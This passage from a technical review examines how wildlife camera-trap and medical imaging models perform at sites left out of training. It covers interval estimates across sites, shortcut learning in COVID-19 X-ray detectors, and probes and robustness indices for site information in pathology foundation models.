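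Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested DeepFaune-SSA, a similar model for 33 kinds of African animal. The 31,131 test images came from projects in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had supplied no training data. The model identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images, with little difference between savanna (89.4%), desert (91.3%) and woodland (89.7%).

SpeciesNet scored 53.0% in the same test, mostly because it often gave broad labels rather than because it failed to recognise animals at new sites. It named a species in only 57% of images and was right in 93.6% of those. In another 31.7% of images, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Counting those labels as correct would raise its score to about 85%. A broad label is useless for an alert about one species but may be enough to sort pictures for a survey. Washington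 State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* reports that current tools appear good enough for many common species in standard ecological models, but rare and easily confused species remain a problem.

Fergus also tested two models that find and name animals in a single step, trained on the same regional images as DeepFaune-SSA. They found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures and named the species correctly in about 55%. Fergus attributes the difference to the two-step design because the regional training images were the same, but MegaDetector had already been trained on millions of images from many other projects. That broader training may matter as much as separating the two steps.

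New cameras within projects used for training may also be easier than new projects. Fergus had divided the African training data by site, so the African model's first test used cameras left out of training. The classifier's average F1 on cropped images in that test was 0.991, while the full system scored 0.902 in the three new countries. The detector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the new images, so most of the errors were misidentifications.

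### The number of sites sets the precision

Beery and colleagues measured a 41% error rate on 23,275 images from nine new locations. Pictures from one camera share an angle, a background and a local mix of animals, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. The margin of error is therefore wider than the roughly 0.6 percentage points it would be if every image were independent. To predict the error rate at a tenth location, we need to know how much it varied across the first nine.

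Let *s* be the standard deviation of a model's accuracy between sites, and *n* the number of sites in the test, drawn at random. The 95% interval for average accuracy is then

average ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *t* is a multiplier that grows when there are few sites from which to estimate *s*. It is 2.31 for nine sites and 4.30 for three.

A realistic value for *s* is 12 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues divided their 36 locations into five groups of about seven and tested on each group in turn. Their best model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the groups. If every location in a group counted equally, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points between single locations (5.7 × √7), or somewhat less if a few busy cameras dominated each group. Jeon and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely across their 546 camera traps.

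| New sites in the test | 95% interval for average accuracy | Chance of missing a failure that affects 10% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±30 points | 73% |
| 9 | ±9 points | 39% |
| 29 | ±5 points | 5% |
| 48 | ±3.5 points | 0.6% |

More images can't make up for too few sites. With 100 independent images from each of nine sites, the interval would be about ±10 points, and with all 23,275 images it is still ±9. An interval can't be calculated from a single site, because one site can't show the spread between sites. Schneider and colleagues note that an earlier study by Tabak and colleagues, which reported 81.8% accuracy at a new location, tested only that one.

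The last column of the table concerns failures that occur at only some sites, such as a camera angle the model cannot handle. If 10% of sites have the problem, the chance that nine random sites all lack it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Developers need 29 sites to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that developers pick test sites at random from all the places where people will use the model. Norman and colleagues advise ecologists to plan surveys so that cameras cover each broad type of background, which makes a test less likely to miss a whole habitat.

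The gap between known and new locations is less certain than the score at new locations, because the known locations are also a small sample and may happen to be easy. With ten known sites, nine new ones and the same 12-point spread, the interval for the gap is about ±12 points. Beery and colleagues' 22-point gap for whole images is clearly larger than that, but their 11-point gap for crops is not, unless the spread between sites was smaller for crops. A better design rotates the sites, as Schneider and colleagues did, so that each site is new in one round and known in the others. Developers can then compare accuracy at the same site with and without training there.

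Both of Fergus's studies estimate uncertainty by randomly drawing whole clusters of images from the test set, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculating the accuracy. They repeat this 1,000 or 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the British study, DeepFaune led the British version by 2.6 points. Resampling bursts gave an interval of 1.8 to 3.3, a clear lead. Resampling contributors, who roughly correspond to sites, gave −0.2 to 4.6, so the lead might not hold at other sites.

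For the African model, Fergus resampled camera sites in Kenya and Malawi, and bursts in Namibia, where the data had no site names. The Namibian and Malawian datasets have similar numbers of images, but the Namibian interval is about half as wide (90.5–92.0% against 88.0–91.1%) and is probably too narrow. Resampling sites also works poorly when there are very few of them, since three sites allow only ten different resamples.

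When Fergus trained the British model on a random tenth of the images, it did about as well on the outside photographs (88.7%) as when it was trained on all the images (87.9%). The smaller sample probably still included most of the same cameras, so the images left out were mainly repetitive. Adding cameras is a more promising way to close the gap, but a handful may not be enough. Beery and colleagues saw no steady improvement as they went from two training locations to ten, and they expected the gap to narrow only with many more.

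### What a gap proves

If the gap is larger than its interval, the internal score overstates how well the model will do at new cameras and should not be relied on, whatever caused the gap.

A gap in performance between known and new sites does not prove that the model uses the background, because unfamiliar-looking animals or a different mix of species can also cause one. Developers can check for a change in the mix by comparing recall for each species at known and new sites, provided that each species appears at several, which rare species often don't. Fergus's British test had only three images of red squirrels, all from one burst, so it could not measure performance on that species. Unfamiliar-looking animals are harder to rule out. Norman and colleagues' classifiers, trained on whole images from one disturbance level, scored 0.77 on known cameras, 0.32 on new cameras at the same level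 and 0.27 on new cameras at other levels. Changing the camera lowered the score far more than changing the disturbance level, but a new camera changes both the background and the view of the animal.

A small gap doesn't prove that the model recognises the animal either. If one species gathers at water holes throughout a region, a model that has learned to look for water will pass at every new camera there. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) describes a model that identified bighorn sheep about as accurately at new sites as at training sites, once its training images had varied enough backgrounds. The model may well have learned what a sheep looks like, or it may have relied on the scenery, since the new sites were in the same region, where sheep habitat may look much alike. Testing at held-out sites can't show which explanation is right. Developers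 can make the test harder by holding out whole habitats or projects instead of single cameras. To find out which part of the picture the model uses, they have to change the background while keeping the animal, or remove the animal.

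## Testing at hospitals left out of training

Developers of medical models can rarely choose test sites as neatly as Beery and colleagues chose camera locations. A new hospital changes the patients, scanners, labelling and mix of diseases all at once, so developers need to investigate separately why a model's score drops there.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan measured some of these differences in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They used the same four X-ray collections as Compton and colleagues: NIH's, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and PadChest. In the images they selected, patients over 65 make up 63% of PadChest, 32% of CheXpert and 12% of NIH.

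The labels can also be wrong, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports. It labelled one MIMIC-CXR image as pneumonia even though the radiologist had reported no signs of it. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with equal numbers for each label, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. They agreed with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels.

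The mix of diseases among the negative cases can change a model's AUC, although the share of positive cases does not affect it. Suppose a model ranks a pneumonia patient above a healthy one 90% of the time, but above a patient with some other lung problem only 65% of the time. If three-quarters of the patients without pneumonia are healthy, its AUC is 0.84. At a hospital where only a quarter of them are healthy, the same model's AUC is 0.71, even though no shortcut has stopped working.

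### Two COVID-19 datasets

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated one such drop in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They studied models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many such models appeared in the first months of the pandemic, but developers had usually published instructions for building a model instead of the model itself. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different models. The researchers therefore trained hundreds of variants of a typical model, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

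Dataset I took its images with and without COVID-19 from different sources, as was usual. The 408 COVID-19 images came from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and the images without COVID-19 came from NIH's collection of 112,120. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test because its 1,596 images with COVID-19 and 96,270 without it all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published both sets.

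Models trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. This presumably means half of the AUC's margin above 0.5, since halving the AUC itself would leave a model no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.98, for example, would fall to 0.74.

Models trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I had the same problem. This surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts. But Dataset II shared Dataset I's main flaw, since all its positives came from one collection and all its negatives from another. The negatives came from one hospital before the pandemic, and the positives from several hospitals during it.

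Unsupervised domain adaptation, a common fix that trains a network to discard information about an image's source, also fails when all positives come from one collection and all negatives from another. The network then cannot discard information about the source without discarding information about the diagnosis.

### Ruling out other explanations

A large network may be more prone to learning incidental details, so the researchers first tried two simpler models, the older network AlexNet and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs. The gap was no smaller with either. It also did not shrink when they trained the model to predict COVID-19 alone instead of alongside 14 other findings.

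The gap could more plausibly have come from differing definitions of COVID-19. An X-ray chosen for a scientific paper probably shows the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish positives were patients with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs might look normal. A model could have learned the real signs of COVID-19 and still missed those patients. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted.

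The researchers concluded that misleading correlations were the best remaining explanation, but these checks did not rule out every other one. After they set aside images for validation and testing, Dataset I had only about 330 COVID-19 images left for training, so models trained on it may have learned too narrow a picture of the real disease. To show that the models used a shortcut, the researchers needed evidence about which features changed the predictions.

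### Finding the features behind the predictions

The researchers began with saliency maps, a type of attribution map. Their method, Expected Gradients, takes a reference image (here, a training X-ray without COVID-19) and gradually blends it into the X-ray under study. At each stage it measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's output. The importance of pixel *i* is

*φᵢ* = average of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*,

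where *xᵢ* and *x′ᵢ* are the pixel's values in the X-ray and the reference, and *f* is the model's output for the blended image. The average runs over many reference images and many stages of blending.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, arrows that appeared only in the repository's images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these features to assess COVID-19. In one positive image, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

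A saliency map shows which regions of an image affect a model's output, but not which features in those regions matter. The researchers therefore trained a CycleGAN to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into imitations of X-rays with it, and the reverse. Two of its networks translate the images, and two others are trained to distinguish the imitations from real X-rays. The translating networks are trained to produce images that the other two classify as real. Training also penalizes them if an image translated there and back differs from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

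The translators made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness along the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably switched their predictions to the new class when given the translated images. They must have relied on something the translators had changed, but the lungs, markers and borders had all changed together, so this result could not show which mattered.

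To test one feature at a time, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

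Any crude edit might change a network's output, so they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated a *p*-value as (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number that had a greater effect than the marker. The *p*-value was 0.001 for the positive image, because no random patch lowered its score by more than the marker did, and 0.005 for the negative image, because four random patches raised its score by more.

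Shoulder position had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. When the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to the top corners, its log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a greater effect.

The marker swap is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop on Dataset II, because the prediction changed while the lungs stayed the same. The swap does not measure how much of the model's performance depended on markers.

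### Shortcuts that also work at the new hospital

Some cues, such as chest drains, can work as shortcuts at many hospitals, unlike laterality markers. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection of the X-ray (whether the beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front). The networks also performed both tasks well on the other dataset. The difference in shoulder position between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets.

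Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of COVID-19 patients have front-to-back X-rays, compared with 20% of other patients. A model that detects only whether an X-ray was taken front-to-back gets an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals, so it has no generalization gap even though it has learned nothing about how COVID-19 affects the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that a good external score is not enough to clear a model. They attribute the half of their own models' performance that was lost to shortcuts that did not transfer, and some of the remaining half to shortcuts that did. By their estimate, only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

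That estimate is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it. Some of the lost performance may have come from real signs of disease that looked different in the other dataset. The evidence on transferable shortcuts is also stronger for shoulder position than for sex. The researchers showed that the shoulder cue transfers and that moving the shoulders changes a COVID-19 prediction. For sex, they showed only that a network can recognise it in both datasets, and they did not test whether the COVID-19 models used it.

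External testing still worked well in this study for catching cues that did not transfer. The performance drop on the second dataset was the first sign of a problem, and the researchers made the saliency maps afterwards to explain it. The patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* as evidence that models need external validation and better training data. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing medical AI, similarly treats testing at several centres as stronger evidence that a model responds to disease rather than to the quirks of one dataset.

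A small drop in performance at a new hospital is evidence that a model does not rely on shortcuts based on local markers, machines or image processing, provided the new hospital differs in those respects. It provides little evidence about whether the model relies on a cue that is linked to the disease at both hospitals.

If the developers suspect a particular shared cue, they can group the X-rays by that cue and calculate the AUC within each group, just as they would within each site. In the example above, the AUC would be 0.5 among front-to-back X-rays and 0.5 among back-to-front ones. Cues that nobody has thought of are harder to find this way.

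Some shared cues may be useful. DeGrave told the Allen School that a model might infer that a patient is elderly and predict a higher risk because COVID-19 is more common in older people. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age might count it twice.

According to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply images from patients with and without the disease. The hospital would then no longer perfectly predict the diagnosis, although a model could still use sex and projection as shortcuts. They also advise researchers to ask clinicians which other cues a model might use.

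### Seven networks and four collections

Rafferty and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025. They trained seven types of network on each of the four public collections and tested every network on all four. The networks predicted six labels: pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs and no finding. All the X-rays were taken with the beam passing from back to front, so the networks could not use projection as a shortcut.

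The AUCs below are averages over the seven networks and six labels.

| Trained on | Tested on PadChest | Tested on NIH | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| NIH | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| CheXpert | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| *Share of images with no finding* | *75%* | *69%* | *45%* | *23%* |

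The average AUC was 0.88 on internal tests and 0.63 on external ones. Comparing results within a column is more informative than comparing them within a row, because every network in a column was tested on the same patients and labels. On the CheXpert test set, the networks trained on CheXpert scored 0.81 and the others scored 0.51 to 0.59. Difficult patients or poor labels in the test set therefore cannot fully explain this difference.

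In each column, the local networks beat the average of the others by 0.21 to 0.27. Some of this advantage may come from local shortcuts or from learning errors in the local labels. Developers can make the same comparison at a held-out hospital by training a second model on some of its images. If this local model also does badly, the hospital's cases or labels are probably difficult, and the original model may not be at fault.

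Both local and outside networks scored highest on PadChest, followed by NIH, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The share of images with no finding follows the same order, possibly because healthy patients are easier to tell apart from sick ones than sick patients are from each other. Four collections are too few to establish this explanation, but they show why AUCs from different hospitals are hard to compare directly.

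Labelling software does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same program, yet networks transferred poorly between them (0.52 and 0.63). NIH and PadChest used different programs on reports in different languages, and networks transferred best between those two (0.82 and 0.81).

Age may explain part of the drop for some networks. One network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.92 on NIH images but 0.72 on PadChest, where patients over 65 are far more common. Among NIH patients, its AUC was 0.94 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.61 for those over 65.

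Rafferty and colleagues conclude that performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the type of network. In one large exception, two networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, had almost identical internal AUCs (0.872 and 0.875) but scored 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. Their internal AUCs therefore gave no indication of which would transfer. PadChest's test set had only about five images of a collapsed lung, a label that counts for a sixth of the average AUC, but errors on that label could account for at most 0.17 of the 0.375 difference.

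The cut-off scores for reporting a disease transferred even worse. The researchers chose them using images from the training collection and kept them for the other collections, as a hospital often would. One network trained on NIH images had an average sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 76% on NIH's own test images. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, so it reported nearly every disease in nearly every patient. New cut-offs would help, but they would not change the network's AUC there, which was only 0.66.

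Many of these external results are surprisingly poor. Several averages in the table are close to 0.5, while Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models had AUCs between 0.725 and 0.815 at their held-out hospital. A model that loses a shortcut should keep whatever it has learned about the disease. Either these networks had learned very little about disease, or the different contrast and processing of the new images disrupted them more generally. The AUCs don't show which explanation is right.

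Like Dack and Dai, Rafferty and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the four collections an image came from. Its F1 score was 0.993, almost perfect, although it recognised only 90% of the CheXpert images. The researchers take this as a sign that disease models may exploit differences between collections. That is a danger when developers pool collections, but each disease network in this study had trained on only one, so recognising the collection could not have helped it tell sick patients from healthy ones during training. Any location-bound shortcut it learned must have come from differences within that collection, such as those between wards or scanners.

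### Results for each hospital

*TRIAGE* asks developers to report results for each site as well as the pooled average. In August 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* described a test of RBfracture, a commercial program, on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals. Its overall sensitivity was similar at all three (80% to 86%), but for wrists and hands it was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the others. The program may have relied on a shortcut that was missing at that hospital, or the hospital may have positioned hands differently or happened to see more subtle fractures. Three hospitals are too few to show how common such gaps are.

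In the United States, manufacturers increasingly mention multi-site testing, but many give few details. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,227 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. This covers all AI devices, about three-quarters of which are for radiology, and the test sites may also have supplied training data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that only 127 of 691 devices cleared by 2023 (18%) had reported their study locations, with a median of four. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found clinical testing for 208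 of 717 radiology devices (29%). The FDA's non-binding draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to name the study sites for both development and validation data in a device's labelling, and says that separate results by geographic site and equipment are generally appropriate.

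## Testing whether a model has encoded the site

Zech and colleagues' hospital classifier showed that X-rays contain information about where they were taken, but not whether a separate pneumonia model had encoded it. To check a particular model, developers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the site from the model's internal features.

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. The test has four steps:

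1. Freeze the model's weights, so that the test cannot teach it anything new about the site.
2. Run images from known sites through the model and save the features from one layer, usually the last before the output.
3. Train the probe, often a logistic regression, to name the site from these features.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on other patients from the same sites.

Developers compare the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the site with chance, the accuracy of always guessing the most common site. They also train a probe on the same features to predict the real label, such as the disease.

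A site probe can give misleading results when the mix of labels differs between sites. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, even the output of a model that uses only the lungs contains some information about the hospital. Developers can avoid this by using equal numbers of each label from each site.

An untrained network is another useful comparison. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) probed networks on brain MRI scans from six sites. At the deepest layer, the site score was 0.87 for a network trained on brain scans and 0.88 for one with random weights. Differences between scanners evidently remain detectable after the scans pass through random weights, so a high score does not show that a model learned to detect the site during training.

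### Ten pathology models

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, and each laboratory's stains and scanner give its slides a characteristic look. Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from huge numbers of tissue images, and train a small classifier on those features for each task. Any site information in the features is available to every classifier built on them.

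De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, probed ten pathology foundation models. They used 2,000 small tissue patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, in 20 of the 25 possible combinations. Always guessing the most common class would be right 25% of the time for both centre and cancer type. Depending on the model, the probes predicted the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches and the cancer type for 69% to 83%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the cancer probe, because some patches contain too little information to identify the cancer, while the stain colours every patch.

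To measure which kind of information dominates, de Jong and colleagues introduced the Robustness Index. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. The index is

*R* = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Suppose a breast-cancer patch from centre A has five nearest neighbours: two breast patches from A, one breast patch from B and two colon patches from A. Three share its cancer type and four share its centre, so *R* is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than centre in deciding which patches lie close together.

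Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest at 0.74. On De Jong and colleagues' data, a model that ignored the centre would score about 4, rather than the infinitely high index they describe as ideal, because a quarter of each patch's neighbours would still share its centre by chance. A model that grouped patches only by centre would score about 0.25.

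A model with a good index can still encode the site. For example, a logistic regression on Virchow2's features predicted the centre correctly for 96% of patches and the cancer type for 79%.

### Errors that come from the same centre

De Jong and colleagues also examined whether the centre affected predictions. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among its closest neighbours. When the classifier mislabels a patch, one can list the neighbours that caused the error. If it labels a breast patch from centre A "colon", for example, these are the colon patches among that patch's closest neighbours.

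This analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, which had images from all five centres. If the centre had no effect, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

This is evidence that the centre changes predictions, which a probe alone cannot provide. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares all the features and, unlike a logistic regression, cannot learn to ignore the ones that describe the stain. De Jong and colleagues therefore checked the logistic regression's errors too, and found that it more often misclassified the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre. That suggests the centre affects both classifiers, but some of these patches may be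 hard for any method to classify.

### PathoROB

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB. It has four datasets with about 100,000 patches, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where some of the team work, probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy across 20 models.

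PathoROB uses a different formula for the Robustness Index. In the original version, a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre counts in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing which similarity brought the patches together. The new version ignores such neighbours, as well as any from the same slide. It counts only neighbours with the same class from another centre (SO) and neighbours with another class from the same centre (OS):

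index = SO / (SO + OS).

In the example with five neighbours, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the index is 0.33. The index runs from 0 to 1, with the two influences equal at 0.5, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) note in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877.

The average can leave out most of the patches in a dataset. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, PathoROB's dataset of lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, only 10% to 46% of patches had any SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. The index excludes the rest, and the excluded patches differ between models.

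Grisi and colleagues proposed a score that covers every patch. They measure its average distance to the five nearest SO patches, *d*(SO), and to the five nearest OS patches, *d*(OS), and calculate

margin = [*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)] / [*d*(OS) + *d*(SO)].

A patch has a negative margin when wrong-class patches from the same centre are closer to it than right-class patches from other centres. On Camelyon, the share of patches with a zero or negative margin ranged from 9% for the best model to 99% for the worst.

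Developers can improve these scores with further training. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, the main clusters in its Camelyon features partly followed the medical centre and were unrelated to cancer. Afterwards they followed cancer and were almost unrelated to the centre, even though the fine-tuning used no images from those centres. Overall results on other pathology tasks also improved, so removing some of the site information did not seem to discard useful biological information.

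Filiot and colleagues caution that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model will work in a new laboratory. A probe might still identify the centre from the fine-tuned features, since site information can remain after it stops affecting the main clusters.

### Why an encoded site may not be used

Site information is encoded if a probe can read it from a model's features, and used if it changes the model's predictions. A simple model shows how the first can be true without the second. Suppose a pneumonia model has two final features, where *h*₁ measures cloudiness in the lungs and *h*₂ measures the scanner's contrast. Its output, in log odds, is

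score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂.

If *h*₂ is always 3 units higher on one scanner, a probe can identify the scanner perfectly, whatever the value of *w*₂. If *w*₂ is 0, changing the scanner has no effect on the score. If *w*₂ is 0.5, switching to the scanner with the higher *h*₂ adds 1.5 to the log odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by about 4.5.

With a foundation model, *h*₁ and *h*₂ exist before anyone has chosen the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Whether a diagnostic classifier uses the site depends largely on the images and labels its developers train it on.

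Grisi and colleagues used a method from PathoROB. They trained classifiers on the same frozen features while gradually increasing the association between centre and diagnosis in the training images, from none to complete. The number of images per class and the number per centre stayed the same. The test images were balanced, so relying on the centre could not help.

One version of the experiment used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals and four models that summarise whole slides. A probe could identify the hospital almost perfectly from all four models' features. But averaged over the whole range of associations, the classifiers lost 6.5% of their above-chance accuracy with MOOZY, 7.8% with PRISM, 18.9% with TITAN and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath. These differences could not be predicted from the probe results alone.

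The margin predicted accuracy loss better. Across the 20 patch-level models, those with a higher median margin lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. PathoROB's index did about as well. At centres that supplied no training images, the correlations for the margin were weaker (0.64 to 0.85), because performance there also depends on how well the classifier generalises to unfamiliar images.

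Models that encode the image source more strongly can also transfer better. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate tissue from nine slides, each from a different patient. HistoEncoder's features gave the highest accuracy both for identifying the slide (90%, against 11% for guessing) and for grading cancer on a slide left out of training (60%). Virchow2's features were less accurate on both tasks, at 81% and 47%. HistoEncoder had been trained specifically on prostate tissue, which may have given it better features for both. The slides all came from one hospital, so the study concerns differences between slides rather than sites.

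### Probes at different depths of a chest X-ray model

Probes can also predict the disease instead of the site. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) did this with MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They froze its image network and attached 17 probes at successive depths, each trained to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. They then compared the probes' confidence between groups of patients, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

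The idea came from Boland and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in training images. Noise spread over the whole image raised confidence in early layers, while a small coloured square raised it in later ones. In NIH's X-rays, MedCLIP's confidence about collapsed lungs rose in the later layers. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a localised shortcut, but the final probe did only slightly better on patients with drains (AUC 0.840) than on those without (0.812). The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers saw an unlabelled drain in three of the five images they inspected.

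Pedersen and colleagues also compared two makes of scanner in PadChest, the Spanish collection. Confidence about collapsed lungs rose early, as it would with a diffuse shortcut, but only four test patients scanned on one make had a collapsed lung. Images from that make also carried an "R" marker, so the researchers could not tell which kind of shortcut, if any, was involved.

The AUCs are more informative. The final probe's AUC was 0.875 on all the PadChest test images, but 0.801 on those from Philips scanners and 0.852 on those from the other make. As with Zech and colleagues' pooled model, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either scanner make. Of the 82 test patients with a collapsed lung, 78 were imaged on Philips scanners. Given the group sizes, these AUCs mean that the 78 patients scored higher, on average, than about 80% of the unaffected patients on Philips scanners and at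 least 94% of those on the other make. The probe therefore tended to give unaffected patients higher scores if they were imaged on Philips scanners. It may have used the scanner, or those patients may have had other illnesses that resemble a collapsed lung.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Researchers can test whether a model uses what it encodes by changing the encoding and seeing whether the predictions change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this with patients' ages in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They trained networks on NIH's X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicted age from the same features.

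Training normally uses each output's errors to adjust the shared features so that the output becomes more accurate. Brown and colleagues multiplied the adjustments from the age output by a chosen number. Positive numbers made the features carry more information about age, while negative numbers reversed the adjustments, so the features carried less. They trained 125 networks, five with each of 25 values.

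They then froze each network and trained a new probe to predict age. The lower the probe's average error, the more strongly the network encoded age. Without any intervention, the error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age.

They measured fairness as well as accuracy, using how much the rates of correct and false alarms changed with age. If a network uses age as a shortcut, weakening its encoding of age should make these rates more equal across ages.

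Brown and colleagues ran the test on three versions of the training data. In the original, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. They removed some patients to create a biased version with an 11-year gap and a balanced version with almost none.

| Training data | Correlation between age-probe error and unfairness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 (*p* = 0.016) | Weak sign of a shortcut |
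| Biased | −0.67 (*p* < 0.001) | Strong sign of a shortcut |
| Balanced | 0.12 (*p* = 0.22) | No sign of a shortcut |

A negative correlation means that networks that encode age less are fairer. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data.

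A skin-disease model may have encoded age strongly without using it as a shortcut. Acne patients were on average almost 19 years younger than other patients, and the model missed more acne in older people. But changing the age encoding had no statistically significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

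### What the same test would need for sites

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut involving race in a model for enlarged hearts, but they did not test for one involving site. To do that, developers would need to know the hospital or scanner for every training image and replace the age output with one that predicts the site.

Each site would also need patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, weakening the site information would weaken the diagnosis too, as with domain adaptation on DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data.

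Developers would have to vary the encoding enough to move probe performance from near chance to near perfect. The encoding of age could be either strengthened or weakened, but site probes often start above 95%, so developers would mainly have to weaken the encoding of site. That may be difficult, since *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image features, cites evidence that bias can persist after researchers try to remove it from a model's features. Developers could check whether the intervention had worked by training a new probe after each training run.

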